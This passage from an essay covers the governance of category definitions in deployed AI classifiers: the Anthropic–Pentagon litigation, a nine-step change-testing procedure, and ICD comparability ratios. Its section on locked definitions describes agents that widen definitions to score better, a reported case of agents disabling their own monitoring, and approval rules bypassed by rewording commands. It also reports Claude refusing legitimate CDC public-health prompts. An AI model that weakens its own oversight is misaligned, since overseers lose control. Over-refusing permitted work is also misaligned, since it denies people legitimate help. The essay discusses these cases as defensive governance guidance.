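The California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. It also found that Anthropic didn't meet the procurement law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The 2018 law is broader, covering what "any person" might do, which probably explains part of the difference between the rulings.

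Judge Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the department had "ample support" for considering Claude a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Henderson dissented. Anthropic has petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the September ruling leaves the designation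 under the 2018 law in place.

#### Who should set the limits?

Even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't establish that developers may decide how the military uses AI. The California judge accepted that the department can choose any supplier. The lawsuits are about whether the government may also punish a company for refusing its terms, not about who should set the limits.

Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows where its model fails. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the proposed limits were based on an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. If the law is the only limit, an operator can widen a category as far as the law allows, whether or not the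 model can apply the new definition. The results on definition adherence give Anthropic's argument some support, since a model can ignore an edited definition and still look accurate. Anthropic also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The government's best argument for its own accountability is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out a software company. The contract's terms are categories too, and someone has to decide, for example, whether a system that shoots down incoming drones on its own counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any operational role beyond its usage policies, but a commander could reasonably object to making that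 call during an attack.

Developers can also draw a category badly. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. There was no sign of malice, but Anthropic's idea of a dangerous request had interfered with legitimate public health work. The agency, as an operator, could not change the category itself, so it had to wait while Anthropic worked with it on a fix.

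I find neither side's claim to the final word fully convincing.

If a model is unreliable, its developer has good reason to warn a customer or decline a sale. A reliable enough model would remove that objection, but not the objection to mass surveillance. Democratic accountability only works if somebody can find out what the operator has done.

The contract allowed intelligence analysis, so the department could have changed what Claude counted as a hostile vehicle without breaking the terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, so it wouldn't have known about the edit. It also had no technical means of enforcing its two limits. Any check on the edit would have had to come from inside the department.

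## How should a proposed category change be tested and approved?

Before changing a category, an operator should find out which decisions would change and get someone else's approval for those changes. The operator should test the new wording rather than just read it, because a sensible description can make a model worse, as "sharp-pointed nose head" did for fighter jets in Draper's work. Most of this testing requires only a saved set of past cases and a way to run them through the system with both the old and new definitions.

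The procedure below has nine steps, which nobody appears to have tested together. A step is labeled "evidence" if experiments or long practice support it, and "inference" if it addresses a known kind of failure but nobody has measured how much it helps.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the old and new definitions, the author and the reason | Nobody can tell later whether the world changed or the wording did | Evidence |
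| 2. List every action, threshold and report that uses the category | A wider label triggers deletions that nobody chose | Inference |
| 3. Grade the change by its consequences | Serious edits pass as settings changes, while trivial ones swamp the reviewers | Inference |
| 4. Run the same cases under both definitions | Totals hide which decisions changed | Evidence |
| 5. Test unlisted inputs, old categories and paired cases | The model mislabels strange inputs, changes unrelated decisions or ignores the edit | Evidence |
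| 6. Have someone other than the author approve | The edit suits its author, or the author can't spot its flaws | Inference |
| 7. Release in stages | Live inputs differ from the test cases | Inference |
| 8. Keep the old version ready | A bad edit stays in force while someone reconstructs the old text | Inference |
| 9. Review on a set date | The test results go out of date | Partly evidence |

### Recording what changed and why

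Suppose an online marketplace automatically removes any listing that its model labels "weapon". Sellers of kitchen knives keep complaining, so an employee proposes adding a sentence to the policy: "Knives designed for cooking are not weapons."

The record of a category change should contain the full old and new policies, the employee's name, the date and the reason. It should also include anything else that affects the label, such as the threshold, the example cases and the model version. If other software adds text to the prompt, as it did with Grok, the operator should save the complete final prompt.

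The reason for a category change should be specific enough to test. "Stop removing kitchen knives" identifies which listings should be treated differently and implies that the rest should be treated as before. "Reduce complaints" is too vague, because it would justify removing fewer listings of any kind.

Medicine has had to solve this problem because patients' records outlast the vocabularies doctors use to write them. Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998) set out twelve requirements for such vocabularies. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies* still uses them to explain the design of SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for health records.

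One requirement is that the meaning of an existing concept never changes. Its name can change, so "pacemaker" could become "implantable pacemaker" when "percutaneous pacemaker" was added. But the people who maintain the vocabulary should not rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C", because a patient who received the first diagnosis in 1980 may not have had hepatitis C. They should not delete the old concept either, but they can mark it inactive, which keeps old records readable.

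Cimino also wanted each concept to have an identifier with no meaning built into it, so that maintainers could rename or reclassify the concept without changing its code. Maintainers should explain what they changed and why, and should never give an old code to a new concept. Similarly, each concept in the latest version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) has an identifier that will never change, according to *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure*.

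These rules, if applied strictly, would make the marketplace's edited category a new concept, because "weapon" included kitchen knives in March and doesn't in April. Inventing a new name after every edit would be tiresome, and the new name might itself change the model's answers. A reasonable compromise is to give each category a number and each definition a version. Both would be logged with every decision, for example as "category 14, version 3", and neither the sellers nor the model would have to see them.

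One of Cimino's twelve requirements, the ban on catch-all categories such as "not elsewhere classified", suits deployed models badly. Cimino rejected these categories because their meaning shifts whenever somebody adds a new one to the list. The objection is good for records, but a model without a "none of these" option has to assign every unfamiliar object to a listed category. The operator should probably keep the option and avoid comparing the option's totals across versions of the list.

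### Finding the uses and grading the change

The employee knows that the label "weapon" removes a listing, but may not know that it also adds a strike to the seller's account, that three strikes close the account, or that a monthly safety report includes the number of listings with that label. Searching the code for the category's identifier will find some of these uses, and checking which programs and people received the labels last month will find others, such as a spreadsheet that a colleague updates by hand.

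The operator can then grade the change by the most serious thing the category can cause:

| Grade | What the category can cause | What a change needs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It sorts or suggests, and a person decides what happens | A record, an automatic comparison and a saved old version |
| Medium | The system acts by itself, but someone can easily undo the action | The same, plus the tests in step 5 and a second person's approval |
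| High | The action is hard to undo, could seriously harm someone, or changes what supervisors see | All nine steps, with an approver from outside the author's team |

An edit's length is a poor guide to its grade. A change to a label that only hides a listing for a day would be graded medium. Changes to "weapon" are graded high until the marketplace stops tying strikes to the label, because closing an account can end somebody's business. Although the delivery robots' "incident" label triggers no action, an edit to its definition would also be graded high because supervisors use it to judge whether the robots are safe.

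These grades cover only the operator's own checks. A medical device or a high-risk system under EU law may also need outside approval.

### Classifying the same cases twice

Dual classification means labelling the same cases under both the old and the new definitions. Statisticians have used it for decades to handle revisions of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which sorts deaths by cause. The United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth starting with deaths in 1999. The number of categories rose from about 5,000 to about 8,000, and some rules for choosing the underlying cause of a death also changed.

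To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, about 80% of the year's total, and compared their causes under both revisions. For each cause they calculated:

comparability ratio = deaths under the new classification / deaths under the old one

The count of deaths from septicemia, a severe infection of the blood, rose from 17,791 to 21,258, a ratio of 1.1949. Both counts covered the same set of deaths, so the whole increase came from the classification.

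The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* shows how to use a comparability ratio. Wisconsin recorded 317 septicemia deaths in 1998 under ICD-9 and 376 in 1999 under ICD-10, an increase of 19%. Multiplying the 1998 count by the septicemia ratio of 1.1949 gives about 379, so deaths did not rise when both years are counted under the new rules.

Some of the ratios are much further from 1. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's page *Comparability ratio* gives final figures of 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.5812 for Alzheimer disease. The tenth revision more often treats pneumonia as the result of another illness, such as a stroke, and counts the death under that illness. Without the ratio, someone comparing 1998 with 1999 might think that a new treatment had cut pneumonia deaths by 30%.

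A ratio gives only the net effect. The ratio for cancer was 1.0068, a net increase of less than 1%, although a substantial number of deaths moved into the category from pneumonia and others moved out, mostly to HIV and to growths of uncertain type. CDC also warns against applying a ratio for the whole population to one age group, race or sex, because the mix of causes may differ. An operator has the same reason to calculate separate figures for each language or region.

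Hard cases can drop out of the comparison. The coding software rejected about 20% of the 1996 records, and when Anderson and colleagues published their preliminary results, people had coded only 13,703 of the more than 450,000 rejected records by hand. The researchers thought the missing records were unlikely to bias most of the ratios they published, and they left out causes with too little data. An operator who discards every case where the model gives no valid answer may lose the cases most worth reading.

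The comparison also exposed mistakes. Deaths from bacterial infection in newborns seemed to fall by 9%, mainly because of errors in the new software. Deaths from motor vehicle accidents also seemed to fall, by 15%, because the tenth revision required the death certificate to make clear that the vehicle was a motor vehicle. American officials decided that it was enough for the certificate to place the accident on a road or highway, which raised the ratio of new to old counts from 0.8527 to 0.9754. The amended rule took effect with the preliminary data for 1999.

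### The kitchen knives

The marketplace can do the same with 1,000 recent listings from its knives, tools and toys section. The model labels each one under the old policy and again with the new sentence about knives:

| Old label | New label: weapon | New label: tool | New label: toy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 118 | 39 | 3 | 160 |
| Tool | 21 | 609 | 0 | 630 |
| Toy | 5 | 1 | 204 | 210 |
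| Total | 144 | 649 | 207 | 1,000 |

The comparability ratio for "weapon" is 144 / 160 = 0.90. The total fell by 16 because 42 listings left the category and 26 came in. A manager who saw only the ratio would probably be happy with it, since kitchen knives were supposed to leave the category, and wouldn't know about the 26 additions.

Reviewers now read the 69 listings whose label changed. They also read the 118 that stayed "weapon", in case some should have changed. At 30 seconds each, this takes about an hour and a half.

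| Old label → new label | Listings | What the reviewers find |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon → tool | 39 | 34 kitchen knives, as intended, and 5 combat knives |
| Tool → weapon | 21 | Axes and box cutters |
| Toy → weapon | 5 | Plastic swords |
| Weapon → toy | 3 | Air pistols |
| Toy → tool | 1 | A toy saw |
| Weapon → weapon | 118 | 106 weapons and 12 kitchen knives that should have changed |

The edit worked for 34 of the 46 kitchen knives. It also caused 35 unwanted changes, perhaps because the model took the exception for cooking knives to mean that other blades were weapons. The marketplace would wrongly remove 38 listings instead of 46, and start selling 8 weapons it used to catch. If the employee had looked only at complaints about kitchen knives, the edit would have seemed a clear success.

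The employee might add that the exception doesn't change how any other item is treated, then rerun the test. The second run needs some new listings, because wording adjusted to fit the first 1,000 may not work as well on others.

Some of the 69 changes may not come from the edit, since language models can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Running the old policy twice shows how much the results vary without an edit. If the two runs disagree on 20 listings, the edit probably didn't cause all 69 changes. In their experiments on growing label lists, Sharma and Tapadiya avoided this variation by deriving each random draw from a permanent identifier for the image, so an unchanged rule always gave the same image the same result.

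The comparison can't find errors that both versions make. If the model calls a crossbow a toy under both policies, that listing will be among the 813 that kept the label "tool" or "toy", and reviewers won't read it unless they also sample those.

If a system chooses its own actions, the operator should compare its plans under the old and new definitions, as well as its labels. Giving the drone's planner both definitions before the flight and comparing the two routes would show that "tapered metal cylinder" sends the drone to the wrong site, which a test on stored photographs would not reveal.

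### How many cases to check

If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen cases and find no unwanted changes, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. This follows from the chance of finding nothing. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no unwanted change in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

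| Cases checked | Unwanted changes found | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the volume and the consequences. On a site with 200,000 new listings a day, it could mean 2,000 unwanted changes daily.

The limit applies to the mix of cases in the sample, not to each category. If 1% of a parcel company's items are lithium batteries, a random sample of 300 will contain about three. Finding no errors in three cases is compatible with an error rate of 63%. To get the 1% limit for batteries, the company needs a sample of 300 batteries.

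Human review takes the most effort in these tests. The model can label 100,000 old listings under both policies without anyone reading them, and if only 200 labels change, reviewers can read all 200. The rule for 300 cases is most useful when software can't find the cases that matter, such as errors that both versions make.

### Three more tests

The first 1,000 listings came from ordinary traffic, so they may contain few of the inputs where an edit is most likely to fail. The operator should add three small collections and keep them for later edits.

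Unlisted inputs belong to none of the categories. For the marketplace, they might include fireworks, animal traps and photographs with nothing for sale in them. The correct answer for these inputs is "none of these", and the test checks whether the edit has made the model more likely to classify them as weapons or toys.

The operator should compare individual decisions on old categories before and after the change, because coverage and average accuracy can stay level while many decisions change. Sharma and Tapadiya compare every earlier decision on two groups of images, those the system saw before the update and those it first sees afterwards. Their scoring method, PrefixCP, would prevent changes to earlier decisions when the operator only adds labels. They also report coverage for the worst category, which was between 48% and 84% with PrefixCP, against a target of 90%. This is partly because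 the lowest result from many small samples is usually low by chance. An operator who finds one bad category among 200 should therefore test it again on new cases before rejecting the change.

Paired cases show whether the model's classifications change with the policy. For example, a kitchen knife should be a weapon under the old policy and a tool under the new one, and the model passes only if it gets both right. The test set also needs similar items whose category should stay the same, such as combat knives. Otherwise, a model that stopped treating any knife as a weapon would pass.

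Relabelling these collections after every edit would be tedious. Song and colleagues avoided this in their test of image policies by working out the labels from stored facts about each picture. The three AI models that recorded the facts all agreed on 97.5% of 475,569 entries. The marketplace could record a blade's type and purpose once, then work out the right label under any policy that depends only on those facts. A policy about "threatening" descriptions would still need human judgement.

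### Approval, release and return

The approver should receive the reason for the change, the list of uses and the changed cases, with the most harmful mistakes first. The author shouldn't choose which cases the approver reads. Authors tend to read their own wording as they meant it, but an approver can look at the axes and box cutters and ask why they are classified as weapons. If the change would improve the author's own figures, the approver should also come from another team. No study has measured how many bad edits a second person catches, so the argument for this step rests on common sense and on cases like ICE's, where no office was responsible for assessing the change.

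The marketplace can begin a release by labelling live listings under the new policy while still using the old one to decide what to remove. It could then apply the new policy to 1% of sellers, then 10%, then all of them. Splitting by seller is better than splitting by listing, because with a split by listing the site might remove one of a seller's two listings for identical knives and keep the other.

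Releasing the change in stages limits the damage but won't reveal every mistake. Sellers will complain when the model wrongly removes a listing, such as an axe, but nobody is likely to report an air pistol that it should have removed. Somebody therefore has to sample the listings that the model left up at each stage. The operator should also decide before the release what would stop it, for example more than five wrong removals in a sample of 300, because people will be tempted to explain away bad results once it has begun.

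To undo a category change, the operator needs the old policy together with its threshold, examples, calibration and model version. A reset button may not restore these. According to Anthropic, the reset command for auto mode in Claude Code replaces the user's own rules with the built-in ones, so a team that wants last week's rules has to keep its own copy. Restoring the policy also won't remove strikes from sellers' accounts. If the marketplace records a version number with each decision, it can find and cancel the strikes that the bad version caused.

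The review date matters because comparison results go out of date. The preliminary ratio for Alzheimer's disease, based on deaths in 1996, was 1.55. By 1998, doctors were reporting related forms of dementia more often, and Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio for that year would be at least 1.69. A marketplace might repeat its comparison after a month and then once a year, using recent listings.

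### Definitions to lock

Some definitions control the supervision itself, and ordinary operators shouldn't be able to change them through a settings page. A locked definition can still change, but only through the full procedure and with a separate login that few people have. Good candidates include:

- what counts as an incident, an alarm or a failed test
- which destinations, accounts and sources the system trusts
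- what counts as a person's consent or approval
- which people and objects a machine must never treat as targets
- which changes count as low, medium or high

The last one is easy to forget. If an operator can redefine "low", they can avoid every other step.

The agent that these definitions supervise must not be able to edit them at all. A planner picks the plan π with the highest score J(π, D), where D is the definition of its target. If it can also choose D, it picks the highest score over both:

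max over π and D of J(π, D) ≥ max over π of J(π, D)

The agent can never score worse by having the option to edit a category, and it will often score better by widening the definition than by doing the job. A drone that can edit "artillery shell" can count other objects as shells instead of finding real ones. An agent may do this without any hostile motive if it treats a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

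Blocking particular commands gives weak protection, because an agent can often write the same command another way. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring a person's approval for commands beginning with "git push" won't match a push with an extra option between the two words. Storing the definitions where the agent's account has no permission to write is safer. The same applies to the labelled test cases, the examples in the prompt and the program that assembles the prompt, since changing any of these can have much the same effect as changing the definition.

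An agent can also influence a definition by helping to write it. After auto mode has blocked several actions, Claude Code may offer to draft a list of trusted places for a user who has none, based partly on the hosts and storage buckets in commands the agent ran recently. The user accepts or rejects the whole draft and can edit single entries afterwards, but a place the agent used once by mistake could still end up on the list. For a locked definition, an agent should at most suggest entries, and a person should approve them one at a time.

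### Urgent changes

One objection is that some threats can't wait for nine steps. If the marketplace learns on a Saturday morning that someone is selling gun parts disguised as lamp fittings, the parts stay on sale while the change is tested.

Testing is faster than it sounds, though. A model that takes a second per listing can label 1,000 listings in about 17 minutes, and much sooner if several copies run at once. The slow parts are finding an approver and reading the results. A fast path can shorten both:

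1. The employee on duty writes the new definition, and one other person approves it by phone.
2. The model runs the stored test cases, and someone reads the worst changes.
3. The new definition goes live with a milder consequence. The site hides matching listings until a person checks them, and it adds no strikes.
4. The change expires on Tuesday unless it has passed the full procedure by then.

If the wording is too broad, the site may hide many ordinary lamps over the weekend, but it won't close anyone's account. The expiry stops an emergency rule from becoming permanent just because everyone forgot it. But the parts would go back on sale if nobody acted in time, so the software should warn two people on Monday. If a machine is carrying out a physical task, the expiry should wait until the task ends.

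Emergency changes that loosen a locked definition need tighter limits. If a hospital's servers fail, staff may have to send patient data to a backup provider that isn't on the trusted list. A senior person could add that one destination for a day, but an agent shouldn't be able to make the change on its own judgment that the situation is urgent.

The operator should also count how many changes use the emergency process. If most do, either the ordinary process is too slow or people are avoiding it.

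### When review becomes a formality

Reviewers can start approving changes out of habit. Paid testers of Claude Code rejected few of the dangerous commands planted among their permission prompts, and someone who approves policy edits all day might do no better.

Edits in the low grade need no approval, which keeps down the number of edits people have to review. It also helps to ask the approver a question they can't answer by clicking "yes", such as which of ten changed listings are now wrong.

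The operator can test how carefully approvers read proposed category changes by planting faulty edits in the queue and blocking them from going live. If the approvers catch only 4 out of 10, the approval step gives less protection than it appears to. Ten edits are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely, but enough to distinguish careful reading from almost none.

Even if the approval was careless, the record, the comparison and the saved old version will still be available when somebody notices the damage.

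### Categories that nobody updates

A slow procedure also does harm by keeping bad categories in place. The ninth revision of the ICD counted a death under Alzheimer's disease only if the diagnosis was definitive. If a doctor wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia", the death went under "presenile dementia" instead. These are the figures that Anderson and colleagues give for the United States:

| Deaths under the ninth revision | 1996 | 1998 | Increase |
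|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 21,397 | 22,725 | 6% |
| Presenile dementia | 11,877 | 15,672 | 32% |
| Both together | 33,274 | 38,397 | 15% |

The tenth revision moved nearly all of the second group into the first. Anyone who followed only the official Alzheimer's disease figure would therefore have missed more than half of the increase, even though every coder had applied the rules correctly.

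Leaving a definition unchanged should therefore also be a decision that somebody makes on a set date. The operator can keep a list of requested changes, with how long each has waited and what harm the delay has done. At the marketplace, that harm would be the number of kitchen knives removed since the first complaint. If requests wait for weeks, employees will probably start getting the result they want by changing a threshold or keyword table that nobody reviews.
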